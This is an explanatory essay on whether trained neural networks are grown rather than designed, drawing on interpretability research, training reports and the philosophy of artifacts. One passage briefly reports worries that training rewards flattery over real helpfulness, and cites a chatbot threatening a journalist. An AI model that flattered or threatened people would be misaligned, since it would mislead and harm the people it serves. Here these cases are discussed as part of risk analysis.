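# Trained neural networks as grown rather than designed artifacts

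## What engineers write and what training produces

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers write the outline of the program, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the numbers inside it. Those numbers determine whether the network translates Turkish, identifies cars in photographs or produces noise. Because no person chooses these numbers, people who work on the technology often say they grow networks rather than build or design them. Whether that is a good description depends partly on facts about training and partly on older philosophical questions about what makes something an artifact, whether design requires a designer, whether making something gives the maker an understanding of it, and what counts as a malfunction.

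### Weights, architecture and gradient descent

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Many neurons side by side make a layer, and each layer feeds the next. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, which determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The architecture is the arrangement of the computations that use these weights, including how many layers there are, how wide they are, and which neurons pass their results to which. Engineers write the architecture in ordinary code, but it does nothing useful until training has adjusted the weights, which start out random.

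A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its training objective, or loss, is a formula that scores these probabilities, and training adjusts the model to lower the score. The usual formula is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and zero if it gave 1. The formula has no term for grammar or geography, so a model that learns to handle either does so because this makes the next token easier to predict.

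Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

new w = old w − η × dL/dw

Here L is the loss, dL/dw is its slope (how fast the loss rises as w rises), and η is the step size, a small number that engineers choose. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. If its only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 3, and the loss is the squared error, (w − 3)², then the slope is 2(w − 3). At a starting value of w = 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to (0.6 − 3)² = 5.76. The slope is now −4.8, so the next step raises w to 1.08 and lowers the loss to about 3.69. Every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so after twenty steps w is about 2.97.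 A person supplied the multiplication, the error formula, the step size and the example, but the final weight came from repeating this calculation.

In a full-size network, the same process adjusts all the weights at once. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes the calculation behind each update. For each batch of text, the procedure works out how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each of billions or trillions of parameters had been a little different. Large training runs use refinements of the one-line rule above, but the principle is the same. Gradient descent changes only the weights and leaves the network's operations as the engineers wrote them.

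### Who decides what in a current model

Most developers keep the details of training private, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six language models along with their weights, data, training logs and code.

| Ingredient | Who or what settles it | Size in the largest K2-Horizon model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers | 61 layers; about twenty settings describe the whole arrangement |
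| Code for data, training and testing | Engineers | 17 repositories, shared across the six models |
| Training data | Engineers select, filter and generate it | 15.1 trillion tokens at first, then about 1.9 trillion more carefully curated ones |
| Objective | Engineers | Next-token prediction, later scores for success at tasks |
| Weights | Gradient descent | 379 billion numbers, 758 gigabytes |
| Learned mechanisms | Nobody writes them | No one has counted them |

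Reading that file at one weight per second would take about 12,000 years. In July, Kimi (2026) announced a larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The human share of the work is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Engineers choose the data, but much of it is not human writing. The K2 Team's software generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the first stage of training. For some quantities, the team chose a method and took the values from measurements. It picked the mixture of web pages, code and mathematics by predicting how a full-size model would score on tests after training on each candidate mixture, and it took its step sizes from a rule it had fitted to models of several sizes.

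Human purposes shape the later stages of training more directly. After the model had learned to predict text, the team trained five copies of it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each copy specialized in one field: web search, office work, the use of software tools, scientific reasoning, or following instructions while declining to answer where it should. The team then merged the weights of the five copies into one model, which takes a few minutes, and finished with fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, to close gaps that testing had revealed. People thus average and merge weights by the billion without choosing any particular weight for what it will contribute.

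The last row of the table matters most to the description of networks as grown. A learned mechanism is a procedure that no person wrote and that a network carries out because of its trained weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform, have identified some of these mechanisms and call them circuits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers had found only a small number by hand. He expected a single model to contain millions, which is an informed guess.

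### Who says that networks are grown

Amodei credits the phrase to his co-founder Chris Olah, one of the first people who tried to study systematically what goes on inside networks. Olah gave a full version of it in November 2024, in the interview that closes the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*: "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them." He compared the architecture to a scaffold that circuits grow on and the objective to the light they grow toward. He described the result as almost a biological organism and, a few sentences later, as an artifact.

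In his own essay, Amodei puts it more mildly, writing that AI systems are "grown more than they are built." He contrasts them with a video game, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, and compares them to a plant or a bacterial colony. He explains in a footnote that a developer picks the architecture, the broad kind of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis. In both cases, the detailed structure then forms without further instruction. He returned to the image in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) when discussing the difficulty of training a system to follow instructions, which he called more an art than a science.

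Yudkowsky and Soares draw the contrast without Amodei's qualifier "more than." The second chapter of their book is titled "Grown, Not Crafted," and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts AI systems with traditional handcrafted software. Lawfare's review of the book lists the fact that AI is grown among the core sources of the danger they see. Another supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, argues that someone who crafted an AI could at least try to engineer the goal of helping people, whereas gradient descent strengthens whichever mechanism most easily produces behavior that scores well, which may be flattery. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related point to Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. When a chatbot threatens a journalist, its developers cannot find a setting that somebody left on and switch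 it off, because people program the process that tunes the numbers making up the AI, not the numbers themselves.

The phrase also appears in philosophical work. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that nobody drew up a blueprint for how these systems should perform a task, and that networks "aren't built; they're grown." OpenAI makes the same point without the metaphor in its research announcement *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), writing that its staff design the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge." This slightly overstates the point, because the K2 Team chose behaviors when it picked the five fields in which to train its copies, and the checking programs rewarded only those behaviors. Amodei's claim that nobody designs the internal mechanisms is safer.

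Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by background who campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes training as a search in *AI is found, not designed*. Engineers fix the architecture and design the search. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in an enormous space, and gradient descent follows the local slope through that space until it reaches a setting that performs well.

Describing training as a search fits the one-weight example, where the candidates are all the real numbers and the answer is 3. It fits less well in other respects. Searching usually means comparing candidates, and gradient descent compares hardly any. In twenty steps it visited twenty-one values of w, computing each new one from the slope at the previous one. Elmore also writes that engineers are finished when they reach a minimum, a setting that every small change would make worse. Training of the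 K2 Team's largest model did not stop at a minimum. The first stage ended after 15.1 trillion tokens with the step size still constant, and the next stage continued with the same objective. The order of training also mattered. For two of its smaller models, the team got better coding results by starting from a network already trained on mathematics. One could call that network a better starting point for a search, but the result is also what one would expect if training is a kind of growth, in which new structure forms on top of old.

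### Three claims in one phrase

"Grown, not designed" combines three claims about the mechanisms inside a network: nobody specified them, nobody could have foreseen them before training, and nobody can work them out from the finished network, even with access to every weight. Any one of these claims can be true of a mechanism without the other two, though people who use the phrase tend to switch between them. In the one-weight network, nobody specified the value 2.97, but anyone could have predicted it by hand, and anyone who looks at the finished network can see that it multiplies by roughly three.

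The claim that nobody specified the mechanisms is the best supported of the three. It follows from how training works, and none of the writers above disputes it. But people do specify many other things, including which outcomes count as success.

People can foresee some results of training but not others. Soares told Mounk that people cannot predict how capable a new model will be and have to run it to find out. Amodei holds nearly the opposite view, that systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill when they are given more computing power and more training tasks. The evidence on overall scores favors Amodei. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon*, which differ almost tenfold in size, followed nearly identical loss curves after the team rescaled the curves to a common measure, and the team relied on forecasts of this kind to choose its data.

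Forecasting an average differs from forecasting what a particular model will do, and the same team was surprised by how some of its models behaved. One recipe for training on mathematics made the smallest model's outputs lose their variety, so the engineers alternated mathematics with coding instead. Small models that had trained extensively on long tasks tended to repeat themselves in loops, so the engineers added a corrective stage that used examples collected from those loops. Amodei is confident in the trend but also thinks that behavior is very hard to predict from first principles.

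Some mechanisms are nevertheless predictable. Olah told Fridman that every vision network he looks at contains curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines. Nobody writes these units, but a researcher who has studied enough networks can say with some confidence that the next one will have them. This prediction comes from experience, like a farmer's about a crop, and requires no theory of why curve detectors form.

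Whether anyone can read a mechanism off the finished network depends on the network and the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that researchers know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input and can alter any part, yet still do not understand the system because the facts they have are at the wrong level. Olah likens the weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer runs after software has translated a programmer's code. Someone specified that program line by line, but a stranger who has only the compiled version must still work hard to find out what it does. Although Olah does not draw this conclusion, his comparison shows that a system being hard to understand does not prove it was grown.

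Training can also produce mechanisms that nobody wrote but that people can understand. OpenAI researchers produced several by training small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands. One task was to complete a piece of Python code, in which a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers removed everything the model didn't need for this task and examined what was left. Two neurons in an early layer turn the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later operation finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. This small circuit could still do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed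 when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections.

The result is limited because the models are much smaller than commercial ones, large parts of them remain unexplained, and the researchers could only partly explain how they perform harder tasks. But gradient descent produced the circuit, as it does any other, and a person can follow it step by step. The engineers changed the training conditions to make the circuit legible, but they did not write it themselves.

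A person can also specify a system completely without being able to predict what it will do. In his footnote, Amodei lists cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a short rule, among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. A programmer writes the whole rule, and anyone can read it, but often the only way to find out what the grid will look like after a thousand steps is to run it.

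### What counts as an artifact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces the contrast between growing and making to Aristotle, who held that natural things have their origin in themselves, while crafted things have theirs in the craftsperson, in the form the maker has in mind. The standard modern definition descends from this view and defines an artifact as an object that someone made by intentionally modifying material for a purpose. The maker must produce the object intentionally, which excludes the shavings that fall from a woodcarver's bench. The maker must also modify some material, which excludes a stick that somebody picks up and throws for a dog. Finally, the object must serve a purpose, which excludes the scraps of a sheet of paper that someone tears up for no particular reason.

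Consisting of numbers doesn't disqualify a network as an artifact, since philosophers have counted software, languages and musical performances as artifacts. Borderline cases are a more serious problem for the definition. People who walk from the kitchen to the vegetable garden every day wear a path into the lawn without meaning to, and it is hard to see why an identical path should be an artifact merely because the walkers intended it. Intention, modification and purpose are all matters of degree, and several philosophers have refined the definition in response.

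A trained network as a whole meets all three conditions, since its developers meant to produce a language model, altered billions of numbers to get one and wanted it for a use. Its learned mechanisms fit the definition less well, because nobody intended any particular one of them. Aristotle held that the form of a made thing is first in the maker's mind, but nobody had the form of these mechanisms in mind when training began.

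## An addition network written by hand and one produced by training

People can also write a network's weights by hand, in which case someone works out the mechanism before the network exists. This works only for small tasks, but on those tasks researchers can compare a handwritten network with a trained one part by part. The clearest examples are small transformers. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate between attention layers, in which each position in the input collects information from other positions, and layers of ordinary neurons.

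### Addition around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons to add whole numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the sum returns to zero when it reaches 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quite suddenly to nearly 100 percent, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

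The training data contained sums and their answers but no method of adding. The researchers examined the trained weights and found a method that resembles adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so adding 7 and 8 means turning the hand by 210° and then by another 240°. The total is 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3, which is 15 modulo 12. The network does this on a circle with 113 marks.

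It has no hand to turn, only numbers to multiply and add, so it represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosines of 210° and 240° are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°.

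The last step turns this point back into a number. The network gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the size of the clock, and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and with a suitable k this happens only when c is the correct sum. (When p is a prime number such as 113, every k from 1 to p − 1 is suitable.) With k = 1 on the 12-hour clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.87. On a circle of 113 marks, the neighbors would score 0.998, which is barely a difference. Adding the scores for several frequencies separates the candidates better, because the near misses at one frequency are far off at another:

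| Candidate answer to 7 + 8 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 and 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### How the researchers checked

The network has roughly 226,000 weights, and someone hoping to find a tidy procedure in that many numbers may well find one that isn't there. Nanda and colleagues therefore checked the procedure they had found in several ways.

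They first measured how strongly the weights that encode the input numbers vary at each of the 56 possible frequencies. Random weights would vary about equally at all 56. The trained weights showed only six, and later layers use five of those. The weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores consist almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at the same five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 percent. A formula with five cosine terms accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the 1.4 million scores the network gives across all pairs and candidates.

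Patterns in the weights might not matter to the network's answers, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation to see how performance changed, a procedure known as ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. The researchers also replaced the output of 433 of the 512 neurons with the values that simple trigonometric formulas predict, and the network's accuracy did not change. When they instead blocked the route by which the five frequencies reach the scores, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The 70 percent drop is probably the strongest of these results, because it means that whatever the trigonometric account leaves out was, on balance, making the network's predictions worse.

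Once they understood the mechanism, the researchers looked for it at earlier stages of training by measuring how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how well it performed without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs and the five frequencies played no part. Over the next 8,000 passes, its performance on those pairs depended increasingly on the frequencies, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as the memorized answers faded. Most of the mechanism was therefore in place before it could be noticed from the test results alone.

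The engineers caused this unintentionally by training the network with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight stays large only if that keeps lowering the loss, and memorizing some 3,800 separate answers takes larger weights than using the circle does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. With many more training pairs, there was no delay.

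Later work has added to this account without overturning it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats grokking as the case where researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism as it forms. It also reports a later explanation, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one that gets the same results with smaller weights. This theory correctly predicted ungrokking, a new effect in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing when training continues on too few examples.

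*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from, using a simpler network without attention that adds numbers modulo 23. Each neuron starts with random weights that contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. A frequency that starts stronger, and whose incoming and outgoing waves are better aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left. Under the simplified conditions of the paper's proof, someone who knows the random starting weights could therefore predict which frequency will remain in each neuron. This prediction follows from a theory of training, unlike the expectation that the next vision network will contain curve detectors.

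Networks from different training runs use different frequencies and sometimes different procedures. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that some networks add the two points on the circle instead of their angles.

### Writing the weights from a formula

Anyone who knows this mechanism can write a network that uses it. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, published formulas for weights that solve a large class of modular arithmetic problems, along with evidence that training arrives at the same structures. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) has a recipe short enough to follow. For each neuron, the engineer picks a frequency w, draws two random shifts, φ₁ and φ₂, and sets three groups of weights:

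- from the first input a: cos(2πwa/p + φ₁)
- from the second input b: cos(2πwb/p + φ₂)
- to the candidate answer c: cos(2πwc/p + φ₁ + φ₂)

A single neuron of this kind gives a noisy result. The noise depends on the random shifts, so it averages out over many neurons, while the contribution to the correct answer remains. The probability of a correct sum therefore approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

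The third line is a rule about shifts, and He and colleagues found the same rule in trained networks. The two inputs in their networks share one set of weights, so the two incoming shifts are equal, and by the formula the outgoing shift should be twice as large as either. The trained neurons matched this almost exactly.

No person picked the individual weights of the written network either. Its author chose the rule and used a random number generator to set the shifts.

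### A program compiled into weights

Formulas like these solve only the problem they were made for. A more general method is to write an ordinary program and translate it into a network. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer's layers can perform. Some instructions act on each position separately, as a layer of neurons does, while others select positions and average the values there, as attention does. RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

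Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers a program would need but stopped short of producing the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does produce them. One of their examples calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
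```

For the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

In the compiled network, each position has a list of 14 numbers that the layers read and write. Twelve of them hold the input, including the token and its position. The compiler reserves the other two for is_x and frac_prevs. The first line of the program becomes a layer of neurons that works as a lookup table, writing a 1 into the is_x slot wherever the slot for the token x contains a 1.

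The second line becomes a grid of attention scores with one entry for each pair of positions. The entry is 1 if the program allows the first position to attend to the second and 0 if it does not, and the compiler multiplies the grid by 100. Attention turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and each additional point multiplies a position's share by about 2.7 relative to the others. The selected positions lead by 100 points, so they split practically the entire total equally. At the third position, for example, each of the first three positions gets a third. The last line of the program becomes weights that combine the is_x values in those proportions and write the result into the frac_prevs slot.

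A line of the program or a rule of the compiler explains each weight in this network. The network still contains parts that do nothing, so useless structure doesn't prove that a network was grown. The program needs only one attention layer and one layer of neurons, but the network has two of each because the compiler always starts with attention and alternates between the two types. The first and last layers just pass their input along.

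Weiss and colleagues tested whether training produces the same solutions as a programmer by training transformers on eight tasks for which they had also written programs. For counting how often each token occurs, the trained network's attention pattern matched the program's. For reversing a sequence, one of two layers matched. On the other six tasks, the patterns did not match, though the networks scored between 96 and 100 percent. One trained network could sort with a single layer, while the program needed two. The researchers concluded that the network sorted by counting each token, which was possible because the training data used a small alphabet, and that a program that has to sort any alphabet could not use this shortcut.

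Lindner and colleagues applied gradient descent to networks they had compiled. To fit each network's list of numbers into fewer slots, they trained a compressed version to reproduce the original's output at every layer as well as its final answers. The fraction program went from 14 slots to 6 without losing accuracy. A compiled sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its inner workings changed. The original program recorded each token's destination by putting a 1 in one of several slots, while the compressed network seemed to record it as a single number. A fairly short course of training can therefore give a written network mechanisms that nobody wrote, even when the training objective penalizes the change.

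Neither team expects anyone to write a serious language model this way. Lindner and colleagues think Tracr is unlikely ever to compile one, and Weiss and colleagues note that people can write programs only for tasks they know how to solve.

### Training with most weights at zero

Engineers can also specify a property of the mechanism and let training produce the mechanism itself. OpenAI did this in its experiment with quotation marks, which *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, about one in a thousand was left.

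The researchers then gave their models 20 small tasks in Python code and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss on Python code in general. The circuit that closes a quotation has 9 connections. Even at this size, a circuit took a researcher about a day to explain, and the team explained three.

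One of the three decides whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket, and an attention layer averages those marks over the text so far. A later layer checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The averaging step is the same calculation as the three-line program above, with an opening bracket in place of the letter x. Weiss and colleagues had used that program as a building block for checking parentheses, so gradient descent arrived at a routine that people had already written down.

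The routine relies on a fraction that shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a very long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also got the model to add an extra bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Predicting errors on untried inputs is a harder test of an explanation than accounting for known behavior.

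The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They do not expect the method to produce a leading model. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at every layer. In results they call preliminary, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a quotation with the other mark.

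Later work has examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can each be explained, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Ten-digit addition with as few weights as possible

A contest in 2026 compared written and trained networks on equal terms. Dimitris Papailiopoulos had asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 weights, and Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then kept a public ranking of everyone's attempts, called AdderBoard. The rules require that the code surrounding the network be able to run a different task when given different weights, so that entrants can't hide the arithmetic in the code.

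The ranking lists hand-coded entries, with weights worked out analytically, separately from trained entries, with weights produced by a general learning algorithm. By April 2026, the hand-coded record was 10 weights and the trained record was 62. Zarechnev (2026), in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*, has since trained a slightly smaller network. Papailiopoulos attributes the gap to the need for training to be able to find a trained solution, whereas a hand-coded one only has to exist. That is plausible, but the records are only the best results so far, and the trained record could still fall.

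The counts also leave out much of the human work, because they cover only distinct adjustable weights. An entrant can lower the total by moving knowledge of the task into the architecture. The smallest hand-coded entry encodes the positions of digits as fixed rotations that repeat every 19 steps. In the 62-weight trained entry, the architecture places the codes for the digits on an arc, and training set the three numbers that describe it. At this scale, even in the trained category, people specified much of the mechanism before training began.

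"Hand-coded" also needs some qualification. Seven of the 21 entries on that list credit AI tools such as Codex, so trained networks helped write some of the hand-coded weights.

### Two networks with identical weights

Suppose an engineer writes an addition network from a formula, and a separate training run happens to produce exactly the same weights. Was one of these networks designed and the other not?

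In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) worked out by hand weights that would let a two-layer network do modular addition, then compared them with the weights of trained networks. About 95 percent of the solutions that gradient descent reached matched the hand-written constructions, after adjustments such as rescaling and apart from small numerical errors. Some constructions that would have worked just as well never appeared in training.

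One answer is that being designed, like being counterfeit, depends on how a thing came about. A banknote printed outside the mint is counterfeit even if no laboratory can tell it from a real one. On this view, the engineer's network is fully designed, because the engineer had the mechanism in mind and set the weights to match. The trained network is an artifact as a whole, but nobody designed the mechanism inside it.

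How a network was made also affects what counts as a mistake in it. Suppose both networks have the same flaw and answer 1 for 50 + 63 modulo 113, when the correct answer is 0. Both are wrong by the rules of addition, the standard that the people behind each network had accepted. In the engineer's network, some weight also differs from the value that the formula prescribes, perhaps because of a typing error. Nobody prescribed values for the trained network's weights. Researchers who had reverse-engineered it could say that a weight departs from the trigonometric procedure, but they would have derived that procedure from the network, so it would be just as reasonable to conclude that their description was slightly off.

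The historical answer is hard to apply because real histories are mixed. The compressed sorting network began as a program and ended with an encoding nobody had written. Weiss and colleagues trained some transformers to imitate the attention patterns of their programs as well as to produce the correct outputs, so those networks have both a written plan and trained weights. In the formula for modular addition, random shifts help determine every weight. The historical answer can therefore classify such cases only by degree and part by part, which is reasonable but less sharp than "grown, not designed" suggests.

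The other answer is based on structure and counts a thing as designed if its parts fit together to do a job and one can say what each part contributes. By this test, the two networks are classified alike, and for modular addition both count as designed. The test is practical because anyone with the file can apply it. The file also determines everything the network will do, so if one of the two networks gets a certain sum wrong, the other does too, whatever their makers intended.

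But if design is a matter of structure, Nanda and colleagues' network became steadily more designed over thousands of training passes while the engineers only left the computer running. Halfway through, it partly relied on a table of memorized answers and partly used a circle to add. Someone who thinks of design as a thing people do will take this as a refutation of the structural answer. A defender can reply that "designed" describes only the result, but then calling something designed no longer conveys anything about its maker, which is a large part of what people use the word for.

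A network's history shows what a designer did, but it is a poor guide to whether the network can be understood. An engineer specified the mechanism of the handwritten network, and nobody specified that of the trained one. Because the two have the same weights, anyone who can work out the mechanism from the weights of one can do so for the other. Being grown therefore cannot by itself make a network unreadable. At most, training tends to produce networks that are hard to read. A network's origin is still worth knowing before anyone has read it, since a compiled network comes with a program to check it against and a trained one usually does not.

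## A sentiment detector nobody set out to make

The addition network learned a procedure for the task its engineers had set, but training can also give a network a mechanism for something that isn't part of the training objective. In a well-known early case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character of product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was favorable.

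### Eighty-two million reviews, one character at a time

The training text consisted of more than 82 million Amazon customer reviews written between 1996 and 2014, over 38 billion characters in all. The network, of an older type than the transformer, reads a text one character at a time. It keeps a running summary of the text so far as 4,096 numbers, each the value of one unit. After each character, it updates these numbers and uses them to calculate a probability for every character that could come next.

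The researchers trained the network for about a month on four graphics processors. In one pass through the reviews, gradient descent updated the weights a million times. The final loss was 1.12 bits per character, using the usual negative logarithm in base 2. A network that gave the correct character a probability of 0.46 every time would get the same score.

Nothing in that loss refers to opinions. To find out whether the network had learned something about them anyway, the researchers stopped training it and fed its 4,096-number summary of each text into a simple classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They trained the classifier on texts that people had labeled positive or negative, with a penalty that pushes its weights toward zero unless they improve its predictions. On one collection of sentences from movie reviews, the classifier needed a dozen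 labeled examples to match some earlier systems trained on the full set.

Such fast learning suggested that most of the 4,096 numbers were irrelevant to the task. The researchers looked at which units the classifier relied on and found one that accounted for nearly all of its accuracy. On film reviews from the website IMDB, this unit's final values fell into two clearly separate groups, one for favorable reviews and one for unfavorable. A single cutoff on the unit sorted 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised that only to 92.88 percent. A strong earlier system that had learned the task directly from labels scored 91.87 percent, and the record was 94.09 percent.

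To test whether the unit also affected what the network wrote, the researchers fixed its value at 1 or −1 for every character while the network generated reviews. The reviews generated at 1 included praise for hammocks and well-fitting pants, while those generated at −1 included a complaint about a package that arrived blank, "a waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The researchers published a handful of samples for each setting and did not report a success rate, so the test shows that the unit influences the text but not how reliably.

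What the network had learned was also fairly specific to product reviews. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the classifier's accuracy rose by little more than a percentage point when the researchers gave it ten thousand times as many labeled examples. With all the examples, it did slightly worse than a method based on counting short sequences of words. Radford and colleagues point out that people judge a business partly by its hospitality, location and atmosphere, which product reviews seldom discuss.

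### What the researchers had hoped for

The researchers chose product reviews because they wanted a network whose summary would contain information about sentiment, and they thought it unrealistic to expect this from a network trained on novels. They did not intend almost all of this information to end up in one unit. Radford and colleagues call the reason an open question and offer two guesses. A reviewer's opinion helps predict what comes next, so keeping track of it lowers the loss. This type of network also updates each unit's value separately, which may lead it to store one concept per unit.

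Other researchers had already found units in similar networks that tracked the position within a line or whether the text was inside a quotation. The two quotation neurons in OpenAI's sparse models of 2025 carry a similar signal. The engineers wanted legible circuits but had not asked for a quotation detector, so these neurons are a clearer example of an unintended mechanism than the sentiment unit, which its makers had at least partly hoped for.

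### Hilpinen and the sawdust

The standard definition of an artifact requires a maker who intended it, and several philosophers have tried to say exactly what the maker must have intended. Risto Hilpinen's version has three conditions. First, some of the object's properties must depend on the content of the maker's intentions. Second, the object must exist because the maker intended to make something of a certain kind, such as a chair. *Collective intentionality and the social status of artifactual kinds* (Pearce, 2016) gives these two conditions. Third, the maker must accept the object as fitting some description of this sort that was part of the intention. *Definitions of Technological Artifacts*, in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, quotes this condition.

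The review network meets all of these conditions. Its size and subject matter follow from what the three researchers intended, it would not exist if they had not meant to make a language model, and they accepted the result as a language model. Hilpinen allows for collective authors, so it doesn't matter that there were three of them.

Whether the researchers intended to make the sentiment unit depends on how it is described. Nobody intended to make a single unit that tracks sentiment. The researchers were pleased when they found it, but Hilpinen requires them to accept it as fitting a description they already had in mind. They did have a looser description in mind, a representation of sentiment, and the unit fits it well, since the other 4,095 units add only 0.58 percentage points of accuracy. One can argue that they made what they meant to make and were surprised only to find it in a single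 unit. Even this argument doesn't work for the quotation neurons.

Hilpinen calls the unintended leftovers of making something, such as sawdust, residue, and does not count them as artifacts. The quotation neurons were also unplanned, but the OpenAI model needs its quotation circuit to close a quotation, whereas a carpenter can sweep up sawdust without harming the chair. A footpath worn into the ground by walkers is a closer comparison because it is useful as well as unplanned, and Hilpinen does not count it as an artifact either. But a path is a separate object, while a learned mechanism is a working part of something that people meant to make.

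### Thomasson and the concept that came too late

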